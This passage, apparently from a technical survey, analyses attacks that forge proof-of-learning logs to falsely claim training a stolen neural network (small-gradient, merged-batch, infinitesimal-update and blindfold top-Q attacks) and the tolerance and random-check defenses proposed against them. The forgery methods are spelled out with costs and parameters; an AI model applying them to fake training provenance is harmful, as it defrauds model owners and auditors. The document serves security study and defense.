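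The verifier, however, tests only the distribution of the starting weights, so the forger can choose their order. He draws as many random values as there are weights, from the distribution he claims to have used. He puts the largest value in the position of the largest stolen weight, the second largest in the position of the second largest, and so on. Because the verifier tests each layer separately, the forger has to do this layer by layer.

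Suppose that a layer has three stolen weights, (0.9, −0.4, 0.1), and that the random draw gives (−0.7, 0.2, 0.5). In the order drawn, the two lie 1.75 apart. Rearranged to match the stolen weights, the draw becomes (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), and the distance falls to 0.51. No other order of the same three values would bring them closer. This holds for any number of weights. The squared distance between two lists is

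$$\|w - v\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\sum_i w_i v_i$$

and rearranging $v$ changes only the last sum, which is largest when both lists have the same ranking.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives exactly the same result before and after the sorting, because the initial weights are still the same random sample from the right distribution. Genuine random initial weights would almost never be in the same rank order as the finished model's weights, but the 2021 protocol does not compare the two. Sorting 270,000 numbers takes a fraction of a second, so this step adds almost no computing time to the forgery.

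### Altering a hundred batches at once

In the small-gradient attack the forger has to alter every batch separately, which is slow. The merged-batch attack (Attack III) treats the $k$ batches of an interval as a single large one. Write $g_i(W)$ for the gradient of batch $i$ at weights $W$. The forger computes all the gradients at the starting checkpoint and takes one combined step:

$$W^*_t = W_{t-k} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i(W_{t-k})$$

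He then alters the pictures until $W^*_t$ lies close enough to the next invented checkpoint. The verifier does not merge the batches. She runs them one after another, so she computes each gradient at the weights that the previous step left:

$$V_0 = W_{t-k}, \qquad V_i = V_{i-1} - \eta\, g_i(V_{i-1})$$

The forged log passes only if $V_k$ and $W^*_t$ are close together. To limit the gap, Zhang and colleagues use two bounds. No gradient is larger than $\alpha$, and no second derivative is larger than $\beta$, which limits how fast a gradient changes as the weights move. The derivation has three steps:

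1. After $i-1$ steps, the verifier has moved at most $(i-1)\eta\alpha$ from the starting checkpoint.
2. Her gradient for batch $i$ therefore differs from the forger's by at most $\beta(i-1)\eta\alpha$.
3. Each difference affects the weights after multiplication by $\eta$. Adding up all $k$ batches gives

$$\|V_k - W^*_t\| \le \eta^2 \alpha\beta \sum_{i=1}^{k}(i-1) = \eta^2\alpha\beta\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

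(Zhang and colleagues print $(k-1)(k-2)/2$, because their proof counts one step too few. At $k = 100$ the correct figure is 4,950 instead of 4,851, so the slip makes little difference.)

They measured averages of 0.03 for $\alpha$ and 0.025 for $\beta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, which is common for such networks, and $k = 100$, the bound comes to 0.037, or about 1.5 percent of a tolerance of 2.4. The bound strictly requires maximum values, so using averages gives an estimate of the usual gap, not a guaranteed limit. The forger allows for the gap by aiming slightly inside the tolerance. The gap grows with the square of $k$, which limits how many batches he can merge.

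Merging batches saves time because a GPU can process 1,000 pictures together much faster than 100 successive batches of 10, although the forger still has to do the same arithmetic for every picture. But all the batches have to fit in the GPU's memory at once, so for ResNet-50 Zhang and colleagues had to cut each batch to two pictures.

### How long a forged log can be

Zhang and colleagues count each round of altering a batch as three gradient computations and allow ten rounds per step. The ordinary training step adds one more computation, for a total of 10 × 3 + 1 = 31. This gives the limit of about 2,516 steps, beyond which the small-gradient attack takes more computation than training. At $k = 100$, the forger can therefore fit 25 intervals within the limit. Storage is not an obstacle, since 25 ResNet-20 checkpoints take 27 megabytes, compared with 840 megabytes for an honest log.

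This calculation uses the ten rounds given in the paper's text, but that number is uncertain. One table caption gives 20, in which case each step would take 61 gradients and the limit would fall to about 1,279 steps. An early version of the paper reports that a single round can be enough.

That early version also gives the lengths at which a forged log had a smaller reproduction error than an honest one and took less time to make. Zhang and colleagues call the unit a step, but it must be an interval of 100 steps. Thirty single steps would take only 930 gradient computations, far too few to cost as much as training, whereas thirty intervals would take 93,000. Read this way, the successful ranges were:

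| Attack | Model and dataset | Intervals | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-gradient | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 15 to 30 | 1,500 to 3,000 |
| Small-gradient | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 40 to 50 | 4,000 to 5,000 |
| Merged-batch | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 25 to 300 | 2,500 to 30,000 |
| Merged-batch | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 100 to 300 | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Below the lower limit, the checkpoints are too far apart, and above the upper limit, forging takes longer than training. In the first row, the lower limit comes from one of four distance measures, the largest change in any single weight. By the other three, including Euclidean distance, the forged log always had the smaller error. The range for the small-gradient attack on CIFAR-100 is narrow, and a somewhat stricter verifier or a slightly slower program could eliminate it. The range is much wider when the batches are merged.

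The timings depend on the forger's hardware. Zhang and colleagues also timed the forgery on weaker GPUs, down to a Tesla T4, against an honest prover with a Tesla V100. A forger with a slower GPU has to do the same number of computations, but can finish fewer steps in the time that honest training takes.

Jia and colleagues had suggested that the verifier check the checkpoints' accuracy from time to time. To pass this check, the forger makes his checkpoints by adding noise to the stolen weights, a lot early in the log and little towards the end. Zhang and colleagues found on both CIFAR datasets that accuracy then rises along the log much as in honest training. They later extended the merged-batch attack to ten classes of the ImageNet photo dataset.

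### A tolerance that changes during training

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a defense in which the verifier's tolerance for reproduction error starts large and shrinks as the model converges. They had noticed that honest reproduction error is usually larger early in training than late, while the error of their forged logs stays level. A single tolerance must be high enough for the early stages, so later in training it allows forgers more error than honest provers need.

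By their own account, a forger can get round this by placing his later checkpoints closer together, but he then needs more of them. If the verifier halves the tolerance for the second half of the distance to the stolen weights, that half needs twice as many intervals and the whole log grows by 50 percent. For a forger already near the 2,516-step limit, forging could then take more computation than training.

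A lower limit on the size of updates would counter the method more directly, since honest checkpoints usually lie further apart than $\delta$ and the forger's must lie closer together. Zhang and colleagues objected that it would not stop the jump attack, but this objection is weak as long as nobody can make that attack work. They also considered requiring a minimum number of training steps, which would help against the small-gradient attack. However, better engineering could speed up the forgery, and by their timings merged batches already allow logs of up to 30,000 steps. They concluded that none of these measures makes the protocol secure without a formal proof, and pointed to verifiable computation, in which the prover supplies a cryptographic proof of the calculation itself.

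### The dispute over reproducibility

In May 2022, Fang, Jia and colleagues replied to the attack in a blog post, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* They accepted that a forger could exploit a fixed tolerance but doubted the experiments. At $k = 100$, the reproduction errors that Zhang and colleagues reported for honest logs were about a tenth of those in the 2021 paper. Fang and colleagues could get errors that small only by creating and checking a log on the same machine. They inferred that Zhang and colleagues had done the same, which would mean assuming that the forger can use the verifier's computer. They could not check this at the time because they did not have the attack's code.

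If the inference is right, it is a fair criticism of the test, but it does little to defend the protocol. Larger honest errors would force the verifier to set a larger tolerance, which would let the forger place his checkpoints further apart. With ten times the tolerance, he would need a tenth as many. The altered pictures would still have to leave the weights nearly unchanged on the verifier's hardware. They probably would, since Suliman and colleagues found differences of only about $10^{-6}$ per step when they replayed a log on another GPU, though their network was much smaller.

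Fang and colleagues' second criticism is that Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose the checkpoint interval, $k$. They called this a misunderstanding because the verifier should set $k$. They are right about security, but Jia and colleagues had not made this clear in 2021. Jia and colleagues listed $k$ among the inputs to the prover's procedure and said its value did not matter for an honest prover. An interval of 100 steps is also stricter than the whole epoch they recommended, so it seems unfair that Fang and colleagues' later paper called this a weakened version of the protocol.

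An experiment on CIFAR-100 shows why the choice of $k$ matters. Zhang and colleagues had used $k = 100$ and a tolerance of 0.1 of the reference distance. When Fang and colleagues reduced both tenfold, to 10 and 0.01, the small-gradient attack no longer converged. They explain that a gradient never reaches zero in practice, even for a perfectly classified picture, because the software adds small values to some layers for numerical stability. The weights therefore always move a little, and this movement will exceed the tolerance if the tolerance is small enough.

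This explanation does not fully account for the result. Cutting $k$ tenfold also gives the weights only a tenth as many steps in which to drift. The permitted movement per step is the same in both cases (0.1/100 = 0.01/10 = 0.001), so the unavoidable part of the gradient should do no more harm than before. The forged log need not get longer either, because the forger needs ten times as many intervals but each is a tenth as long. The experiment does show that the attack is delicate and that the tested implementation failed at that setting.

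Fang and colleagues also found evidence in the attack's favour. In another experiment, they re-implemented the small-gradient attack, set the tolerance to 0.008 and checked every update. The forged logs passed on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with errors well below the tolerance. The attack therefore works in some configurations but not others, which is enough to refute the 2021 security claim because that claim covered every forger. They agree that Zhang and colleagues reached the correct conclusion.

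The two groups also disagree about whether hiding the training data would help. According to the blog post, the problem is easy to solve if the prover publishes hashes of the data instead of the data, because the optimisation does not seem to converge without the original pictures. Fang and colleagues also describe the training data as essential to the attack, based on experiments they do not present. Zhang and colleagues argue that a forger could use a different dataset and claim to have trained on it, and they tested the attack with data disjoint from the prover's. In principle the original pictures should not be necessary, since the forger only needs data that produce small gradients at his invented checkpoints. Hashes alone would not stop a forger who has usable data of his own, because they require him to prepare all his data before submitting the log, and he already does that in this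 attack.

### Two estimates of the cost

Fang and colleagues also arrive at a much higher estimate of the computation required. They count in forward passes, each of which runs a batch through the model once. The backward pass, which yields the gradient, takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of three. The forger must then differentiate the gradient with respect to the pixels. When Fang and colleagues timed the code released by Zhang and colleagues, this took more than 20 times as long as computing the gradient. They counted this as 40 forward passes, the equivalent of 20 backward passes, although 20 complete gradient computations would be equivalent to 60. One round therefore takes at least 43 forward passes, and ten rounds, plus one pass for inventing the checkpoint, take 431. A forged step then takes as much computation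 as 144 honest ones.

Both groups count a pass over a batch as one unit, whatever the size of the batch. In the early experiments the forger's batches had 10 pictures and the honest prover's had 128, so a count by picture is more favourable to him:

| Method of counting | Honest run | One forged step | Most steps the forger can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 10 rounds | 78,000 gradients | 31 gradients | 2,516 |
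| Zhang and colleagues, 20 rounds | 78,000 gradients | 61 gradients | 1,279 |
| Fang and colleagues, 10 rounds, by batch | 234,000 passes | 431 passes | 543 |
| Fang and colleagues, 10 rounds, by picture | 30 million passes | 4,310 passes | 6,949 |

A limit of 543 steps would allow the small-gradient attack only five intervals of 100 steps. Each would have to cover about a fifth of the distance to the stolen weights, and a strict verifier would reject that. But counting pictures instead of steps measures the arithmetic better, and by that count the limit is 69 intervals. The small-gradient attack needed 15 on CIFAR-10, and the merged-batch attack needed 25. Small batches use a GPU less efficiently, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in arithmetic, but merging the batches overcomes most of that problem. Even with Fang and colleagues' higher estimate for each round, the forger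 could produce a log for ResNet-20 with less computation than training takes.

Most of the forger's computation goes into second derivatives. Fang and colleagues pointed out that he does not need them, because logging a tiny learning rate makes the replayed steps as small as he likes.

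## Forgery without training, 2022–2023: exploiting a fixed tolerance

In 2022, Fang and colleagues published the infinitesimal update attack, a forgery that needs no training, no altered pictures and very little computation. The forger draws random starting weights, places checkpoints along a straight line from there to the stolen weights, and logs a learning rate so close to zero that the verifier's replay barely changes each checkpoint. Like the data-altering attack of Zhang and colleagues, it works because the verifier applies one fixed tolerance to the whole log. Fang and colleagues also proposed fixing this with a tolerance that depends on the size of each update, and both forgeries failed against it in their tests.

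### Checkpoints on a straight line

The forger takes his starting weights $W_0$ from one of the accepted distributions, so they pass the verifier's test of the start. For a log of $n$ intervals he then calculates

$$W_{ik} = W_0 + \frac{i}{n}\,(W_T - W_0), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, n$$

where $W_T$ is the stolen model. If the start and the stolen weights are a distance $D$ apart, neighbouring checkpoints are $D/n$ apart. For every step he also logs a batch of data, its hash and a tiny learning rate $\eta$. The data can be anything, even random values, because the learning rate multiplies the gradient and shrinks every update to almost nothing. The forger therefore does not need the training data, and keeping it secret does not stop him.

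When the verifier loads $W_t$ and replays $k$ steps, the weights move by at most $k\eta G$, where $G$ is the length of the longest gradient along the way. According to the log, they should have moved by $D/n$. The direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third (the triangle inequality), so the reproduction error is at most

$$d(W'_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) \;\le\; d(W'_{t+k}, W_t) + d(W_t, W_{t+k}) \;\le\; k\eta G + \frac{D}{n}$$

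Every interval passes if this sum is no larger than the tolerance, $\delta$. The forger can reduce the first term by lowering the learning rate and the second by using more checkpoints.

Suppose that the random start and the stolen weights are one reference distance apart, which is a fair approximation for ResNet-20. The stolen weight vector has a length of about 55.5. If the start vector is no longer than that and roughly at right angles to it, the two are between 0.78 and 1.1 reference distances apart. With $k = 100$ and as many intervals as the honest log, the forger has 780 intervals, each about 0.0013 reference distances long. If no gradient is longer than 100, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ lets the replay move by at most 100 × $10^{-6}$ × 100 = 0.01 in each interval, or 0.00014 reference distances. The forged error is at most the sum of the interval length and this movement, about 0.0014,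 while the honest error for $k = 100$ is about 0.033.

Shorter intervals do not help the verifier, because they also bring the forger's checkpoints closer together:

| Checkpoint interval $k$ | Intervals | Forged error | Largest honest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 0.000013 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 780 | 0.0013 | 0.033 |
| 78,000 (whole run) | 1 | 1 | 0.955 |

The forged errors leave out the small movement during the replay. At $k = 1$ the honest error is 78 times the forged one, and at $k = 100$ it is 26 times. Honest logs pass only if the tolerance is above the honest error, and then the forged log passes too, so the forger does not need to know the tolerance. The forged error is larger only in the last row, where the log has no intermediate checkpoints and the tolerance would have to be nearly as large as the distance between unrelated models.

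The gap is so wide because successive batches in honest training pull the weights in different directions, and much of that movement cancels out. The forger has to hide only the net movement. Covering one reference distance in 78,000 steps takes a net movement of only 0.000013 per step, whereas noise alone can displace a single step by 0.001.

For the same reason, he can get past the rule of thumb Jia and colleagues suggested, which sets the tolerance to the average size of a few training updates. The updates of an honest run add up to at least the straight-line distance between its start and end, and usually much more. A straight line covering that distance, divided into the same number of intervals, therefore has updates no larger than the honest average.

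On the harder CIFAR-100 task, Zhang and colleagues measured an honest error of 0.333 at $k = 100$. A tolerance high enough to allow this error would also allow jumps of a quarter of the reference distance, so an attacker could get from the random start to the stolen weights in four intervals. The log would show only 400 training steps, but the 2021 protocol sets no minimum.

### The cost of the forgery and the test

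Interpolating a checkpoint takes about one arithmetic operation per weight. Fang and colleagues count this as one forward pass per interval, which is an overestimate because a real forward pass uses the weights for each of the 128 pictures in a batch. By the same count, an honest interval of 100 steps takes 300 passes, and the small-gradient attack takes 43,100 if the forger alters each batch ten times. Hashing the data takes some computation too, but honest provers also have to do it.

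If the forger logs all 780 checkpoints, they take up as much space as honest ones. But at a tolerance of 0.033 he needs only just over 30 intervals, which take up about 4 percent of that space.

Fang and colleagues tested the attack five times on each CIFAR dataset, under the same conditions as their re-implementation of the small-gradient attack. The verifier replayed every update, so the forger gained nothing from top-Q checking. The tolerance of 0.008 was between the honest errors for one step and for 100 steps. The forged logs passed on both datasets. Their errors were much smaller than the tolerance and also smaller than those of the small-gradient attack, by a factor of more than ten on CIFAR-100.

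Interpolation involves no optimisation, so the attack also works in the CIFAR-100 setting where the small-gradient attack failed to converge. There are 7,800 intervals of 10 steps, and each interval covers about 0.00013 of the reference distance, far less than the tolerance of 0.01.

### What a verifier could notice

As Fang and colleagues say, the attack is hard to detect for a verifier who only compares errors with a fixed tolerance, but anyone who reads the settings should be suspicious. In the example above, 78,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ could move the weights by at most 7.8, about a ninth of the distance they supposedly covered.

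A minimum learning rate would be a simple defense, but honest trainers sometimes use very small rates too. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 and raised the learning rate gradually over the first 2,000 steps, which is common practice. The verifier would have to set the minimum low enough to allow such a schedule, or make exceptions. A minimum would make forgery harder, but forgers could still exploit the tolerance with the small-gradient attack, which works at ordinary learning rates.

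The verifier could also check whether the checkpoints lie on a straight line, which is easy to calculate. Fang and colleagues point out that this check is not enough, because a forger can use any path whose checkpoints are close enough together.

### A separate tolerance for every step

Fang and colleagues trace the weakness to what they call the reproducibility assumption, which is that if a verifier repeats an honest training step with the same data and settings, the error stays below some bound. The 2021 protocol uses the same tolerance for every step, although the noise varies, so it is too loose for all but the noisiest.

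A fixed tolerance is especially loose for steps with a tiny learning rate. Most of the noise comes from calculating the gradient, and the learning rate shrinks this noise along with the gradient. A verifier who knew how much noise to expect at a rate of $10^{-6}$ would set the tolerance close to zero for those steps and reject the forged log.

Fang and colleagues proved that a tightest tolerance exists for each step. If someone repeats an honest step many times from the same checkpoint, noise scatters the updates around their average. As a ball centered on that average grows from radius zero, the share of honest updates inside it rises from 0 towards 1. If the updates have a continuous distribution, this share rises without jumps, so for any acceptance rate $\tau$ that the verifier might require, there is a radius at which the share equals $\tau$. The smallest such radius is the tightest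 tolerance, because anything smaller would reject too many honest steps. The same argument works for other common measures of distance, including the angle-based cosine distance.

A second lemma deals with forged updates. If their distribution is also continuous, there is a largest tolerance that accepts no more than a chosen share of them. If that tolerance is below the smallest one that accepts enough honest updates, the verifier cannot both accept enough honest updates and reject enough forged ones. This lemma is less useful in practice than the first, because a forger can adapt his updates to the verifier's rule, and she cannot know their distribution in advance.

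Both lemmas prove that a tolerance exists, but neither gives a way to calculate it. To calculate it, the verifier would need a model of the noise at every checkpoint for the particular hardware and software. She could try to estimate the noise by replaying each selected update many times, but this soon takes too much computation. With $k = 100$ and $Q = 1$, four rounds of replay take 80,000 steps, which is more than training takes.

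Four replays would also be far too few. If each of 200 selected updates independently has a 99 percent chance of passing, an honest log passes only 13 percent of the time ($0.99^{200}$). To accept 99 percent of honest logs, the verifier would need to accept each honest update about 99.995 percent of the time. She would have to know the noise well enough to predict errors that occur once in 20,000 replays.

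The lemmas also assume that the noise is continuous. If prover and verifier can repeat training bit for bit, there is no noise and the verifier can demand an exact match. Fang and colleagues left open how to construct the tightest tolerance and whether a forger could still get past it.

### A tolerance relative to the update

As a practical substitute, Fang and colleagues suggested scaling the tolerance to the size of the update. Write $g = W_{t+k} - W_t$ for the logged update and $g' = W'_{t+k} - W_t$ for the one the verifier obtains by replaying the same steps. Both begin at the same checkpoint, so the distance between them is the reproduction error. The verifier accepts the update if

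$$\|g - g'\| < \alpha \, \min\big(\|g\|, \|g'\|\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is a number she chooses. Fang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, so the error has to be smaller than either update.

They reason that noise should not change the direction of training much. If the replayed update pointed the opposite way from the logged one, it would increase the loss instead of reducing it. Since training succeeds despite the noise, honest updates presumably keep roughly the same direction when replayed. But a fixed tolerance ignores direction when the updates are small, because two tiny updates can point in opposite directions and still be within $\delta$ of each other.

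In the earlier example, the logged update is 0.0013 long and the replayed one is at most 0.00014. The error is at least the difference between these lengths, about 0.0011, while the relative tolerance is at most 0.00014. The forged log therefore fails by a factor of about eight. A lower learning rate would make matters worse for the forger, because the tolerance shrinks with the replayed update. More checkpoints would not save him either. To pass, the replayed update must satisfy

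$$\|g'\| > \frac{\|g\|}{1 + \alpha}$$

which means that at $\alpha = 1$ the replay has to move more than half as far as the logged update.

The rule also limits the angle between the updates. The logged update, the replayed update and the error form the three sides of a triangle. At $\alpha = 1$ the error is the shortest side. The smallest angle of a triangle lies opposite its shortest side, and the three angles add up to 180 degrees, so the angle between the two updates must be less than 60 degrees. For other values of $\alpha$ up to 2, the limit is

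$$\theta < 2\arcsin\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

which gives about 29 degrees for $\alpha = 0.5$ and just under 6 degrees for $\alpha = 0.1$.

In a space of 270,000 dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are almost exactly at right angles, so updates within 60 degrees of each other are very unlikely to be unrelated. However, the relative rule at $\alpha = 1$ allows an error almost as large as the update itself. Honest checkpoints usually lie further apart than the fixed tolerance, so for ordinary steps the relative rule allows more error than the fixed one. A verifier could avoid this by applying both limits.

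### Tests and the cost to honest provers

In their appendix, Fang and colleagues repeated their earlier experiments with the relative tolerance at $\alpha = 1$. The infinitesimal update attack and the small-gradient attack both produced errors above the tolerance throughout, so the verifier would reject both. This is expected, because both attacks depend on the replay hardly changing the weights.

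The relative rule requires almost no extra computation. The verifier already measures the logged updates to rank them, and the replay gives her the other update. The main risk is rejecting honest provers whose updates are small. In the equation that Jia and colleagues use for a training step, the noise does not shrink with the learning rate, and in their experiments the honest error hardly changed with the learning rate at rates well below 1. If this were true at every rate, honest updates would be smaller than the noise at low enough rates, and the relative rule would reject them.

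Fang and colleagues tested for this by training a model honestly at a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual. It passed in all five runs, which suggests that the noise shrinks with the updates over that range. The noise cannot keep shrinking indefinitely, because single-precision numbers have about seven significant digits, and a change of less than about a ten-millionth of a weight's value is lost in rounding. Few honest provers train at such low rates for long, though the first steps of a schedule that gradually raises the rate may come close.

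Long checkpoint intervals are probably a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues measured an absolute honest error of about 19.4 on CIFAR-100 at $k = 100$. At $\alpha = 1$, an honest prover with that error could pass only if the weights had moved more than 19.4 in the same 100 steps, which is over two fifths of the finished weight vector's length of 44.6. The weights may move that far early in training, when they change fastest, but it is a lot to require. Over the whole ResNet-20 run, the honest error is about as large as the distance the weights travel, so the rule might well reject an honest prover. A relative tolerance works best when the interval is short enough to keep the noise small compared with the update.

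The five runs at a low learning rate therefore support the rule, but they do not show how to choose $\alpha$. A smaller value restricts the forger more but also causes more honest provers to be rejected. The right compromise depends on the same noise that makes the tightest tolerance hard to calculate. Fang and colleagues say that their rule is not provably optimal.

### Later use of the relative error

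Choi and colleagues adopted a similar rule in 2023 for a related problem, in which an auditor wants to know what data a developer used to train a model. They divide the reproduction error by the average length of the two updates:

$$\frac{\|g - g'\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|g\| + \|g'\|\big)}$$

This ratio cannot exceed 2, and it approaches 2 when the replay hardly moves. It is at least 1.6 for the forged log in the example. A limit of 1 would reject that log and, like the rule of Fang and colleagues, would require the updates to be within 60 degrees of each other.

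Choi and colleagues tested interpolated checkpoints, which they caught in a different way, but not the infinitesimal update attack itself. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to its fifth checkpoint and then interpolated linearly to a final model. Checking the model's performance would not have exposed the forgery, because a forger can choose points on the line so that the loss on held-out text falls as smoothly as in honest training.

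After a stretch of honest training, a language model predicts the text it has just seen slightly better than text it has never seen. The effect is strongest at the next checkpoint and then fades. The interpolated checkpoints lacked this pattern, which exposed the forgery, and the auditor could detect this by testing only 1 percent of the data. Choi and colleagues note that a forger could imitate the pattern by briefly training each interpolated checkpoint on the right text, but this would change the weights substantially, which might itself look suspicious.

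They also tested replay against a developer who secretly trains on extra data. They added either 50 percent more text from the same source or 5 percent program code to one stretch of 1,000 steps. In both cases the replay ended further from the logged checkpoint than repeated honest replays did. This is evidence that an auditor can tell real differences from noise in a model several hundred times the size of ResNet-20. But the dishonest developer in this test did train the model, so the result is little evidence about forgers who do no training.

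Choi and colleagues also warn that a developer might temporarily train at a lower learning rate than he reports, to make suspiciously large changes in the weights look smaller. They leave open whether this would work without harming the model. The infinitesimal update attack does the reverse by logging a rate far too low to explain the changes.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, write that the vulnerability of replay checks to forged records "has not been fixed yet". Their definition of a training record still puts a constant bound on the noise. An interpolated log with a near-zero learning rate meets that bound if its checkpoints are close enough together, so Chang and colleagues look for a different way to tell forged records from honest ones. *SciCheck* (November 2026), which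 describes a system for verifying deep-learning experiments, still described proof-of-learning logs as forgeable with less work than honest training.

That summary would be fair even if the relative tolerance worked perfectly, because a tolerance protects only the updates that the verifier replays. Fang and colleagues showed in the same paper that a forger can control which updates the verifier chooses.

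## Forgery by controlling which steps are checked, 2022–2023

Under top-Q checking, the verifier replays only the $Q$ largest updates in each epoch, so a forger can influence which ones she checks. Fang and colleagues exploited this in the blindfold top-Q attack, published alongside the infinitesimal update attack. The forger does a little real training in every epoch to produce $Q$ large, valid updates, and invents the rest of the log. The verifier replays the real updates, finds that they match, and accepts the whole log. Even a perfect tolerance would not stop him, because she never replays an invented update.

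### How the forger fills an epoch

The forger builds the log in three stages:

1. He places one checkpoint at the start of each epoch, evenly spaced along a straight line from a random start to the stolen weights.
2. From each of these checkpoints he trains for $kQ$ steps at a high learning rate and logs the weights every $k$ steps. This gives him $Q$ valid updates.
3. He fills the rest of the epoch with points on a straight line from his last trained checkpoint to the start of the next epoch. Each of these invented updates must be smaller than all $Q$ real ones.

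The result is a structurally correct spoof, because honest training could not have produced the invented updates. The forger does not need the prover's training data, since the real updates only have to be reproducible from whatever data he logs.

Suppose that $k = 1$ and $Q = 5$, that the log has 200 epochs of 390 steps, and that the random start lies one reference distance from the stolen weights. Successive epochs then start 0.005 apart. If each real update is 0.01 long, five of them move the weights at most 0.05 from the start of the epoch. The other 385 updates must cover at most 0.055 to reach the start of the next epoch, or about 0.00014 each. These are about 70 times smaller than the real updates, so a verifier that checks the five largest updates in each epoch checks only the real ones.

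The real updates could be much smaller than this. If each has length $u$, the invented ones are smaller whenever

$$\frac{5u + 0.005}{385} < u$$

which is true for any $u$ above about 0.000013. An honest run has to average about that much per step just to cover the distance, so the forger may not need an unusually high learning rate.

### What the forgery costs

Fang and colleagues again count in forward passes. Each real update takes $k$ training steps at three passes each, and every checkpoint takes one more pass for interpolation. Averaged over the $s$ steps of an epoch, the cost per step is

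$$\frac{3kQ + s}{s} = \frac{3kQ}{s} + 1$$

For $Q = 5$, $s = 390$ and $k = 1$, this comes to 1.04 forward passes, compared with about 3 for honest training. Forging the whole log takes 81,000 passes instead of 234,000.

Nearly all of the 81,000 passes are for interpolation, and counting each interpolation as a full pass overstates its computation. A real pass handles 128 pictures. If each interpolation counts as 1/128 of a pass, the forgery takes about 1.5 percent of the computation of honest training. The forger trains for 1,000 steps, compared with 78,000 for the prover.

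The verifier replays the same $kQ$ steps per epoch that the forger trained, so forging takes about as much computation as checking. If the forger knows $Q$, any setting that makes top-Q checking take much less computation than training also makes this forgery take much less. Even by the formula's generous count, forging takes as much computation as training only when $kQ/s$ reaches two thirds, that is, when the verifier replays 260 of the 390 steps in every epoch.

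### The experiment and the remedies suggested in 2021

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on both CIFAR datasets with $Q = 5$. Their forger knew $Q$, made exactly five real updates per epoch, and deliberately made the rest invalid. The verifier always selected the five real updates and found nothing wrong. If she checked more than five, she also checked invalid updates and could detect the forgery.

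Keeping $Q$ secret would help only a little, because the forger can make more real updates than he expects the verifier to check. At $k = 1$, preparing for $Q = 50$ takes 50 real steps per epoch, or 13 percent of honest training.

Jia and colleagues had foreseen this kind of attack in 2021. They wrote that a forger who knows $Q$, or faces a small $Q$, could make $Q$ or more legitimate updates in every epoch by training at an arbitrarily large learning rate. They suggested using a larger $Q$, adding some random checks, and periodically testing the model's performance.

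A larger $Q$ is the weakest of these, since it adds as much work for the verifier as for the forger.

Performance tests make more sense against the forgery that Jia and colleagues discussed, a log spliced together from two honest runs. Its single jump is about one reference distance long, so the forger would need even larger real updates to hide it. Such updates would probably ruin the model's accuracy and might also fail the replay, since reproduction error rose sharply in the 2021 experiments when the learning rate reached 1. The blindfold attack spreads the distance over tens of thousands of updates, so its real updates can be small enough to do little damage. A test at the end of each epoch would also miss the few checkpoints that those real updates affect. Neither paper reports trying performance tests against the blindfold attack.

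### Representative subsets

Fang and colleagues call a subset of a log's updates representative if it contains at least one invalid update whenever the log does. Checking a subset is as good as checking the whole log only if the subset is representative.

Fang and colleagues assume that every log has a representative subset smaller than the log. Taken literally, this is trivially true, because any one invalid update in a forged log is a representative subset, as is any subset of an honest log. Finding such a subset without replaying the whole log is difficult, so they add the condition that choosing and checking the subset must together take less work than checking the full log.

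The verifier cannot identify a representative subset of updates by size alone. An invented update can be as large as one that comes from training on the logged data, and she has to replay both to tell them apart. A valid update is also not evidence that its neighbours are valid, because she starts each replay from the logged checkpoint, whether or not that checkpoint is genuine. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a paper on auditing outsourced fine-tuning, likewise points out that a trainer can compute later steps correctly from a corrupted state.

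Fang and colleagues conclude that a good selection rule would have to account for how updates depend on each other. It might select updates that could not exist unless the earlier ones were correct. Nobody knows how to find such updates, and the question involves unsolved problems about how optimizers train deep networks.

Ranking steps by size can still help detect some kinds of cheating. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights for 200 steps, five of them faulty, and ranked the steps by how unusual their update size and change in loss were. In three runs, the faulty steps used four times the agreed learning rate, and three of the five ranked in the top 15 percent each time. In three other runs, the trainer skipped the five updates, and the top 15 percent included none of them in two runs and one in the third.

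They then calculated how many checks an auditor would need for a 90 percent chance of selecting a faulty step. Choosing steps at random takes 74 checks. Focusing on the top-ranked steps reduced this to 19 for the wrong learning rate, but increased it to 92 in two of the three runs with skipped updates. It also took 92 checks when Xia and colleagues replaced the reported values for the faulty steps with smoother ones, so a trainer who controls the reports can make ranking less effective than random selection.

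### The arithmetic of random checks

A forger cannot steer a random choice. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of the updates in a log are invalid and the verifier picks one at random. She misses the forgery with probability $1 - f$. If she makes $m$ independent picks, she misses every time with probability $(1 - f)^m$, so her chance of detecting the forgery is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^m$$

For a log of 78,000 updates, with $k = 1$, this gives:

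| Invalid updates | 1 check | 10 checks | 200 checks | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but five per epoch (98.7%) | 98.7% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1 |
| One in ten | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| One in a hundred | 1% | 9.6% | 87% | 299 |
| A single jump | 0.0013% | 0.013% | 0.26% | 74,100 |

The last figure assumes that the verifier never picks the same update twice. Her chance of finding a single false update is then simply the share of the log that she checks. For other cases, Xia and colleagues give the exact formula for $m$ different picks from $N$ updates of which $b$ are invalid:

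$$P = 1 - \binom{N-b}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

The difference is usually small. With five invalid updates among 200, ten different picks include at least one of them 22.8 percent of the time, while the simpler formula gives 22.4 percent.

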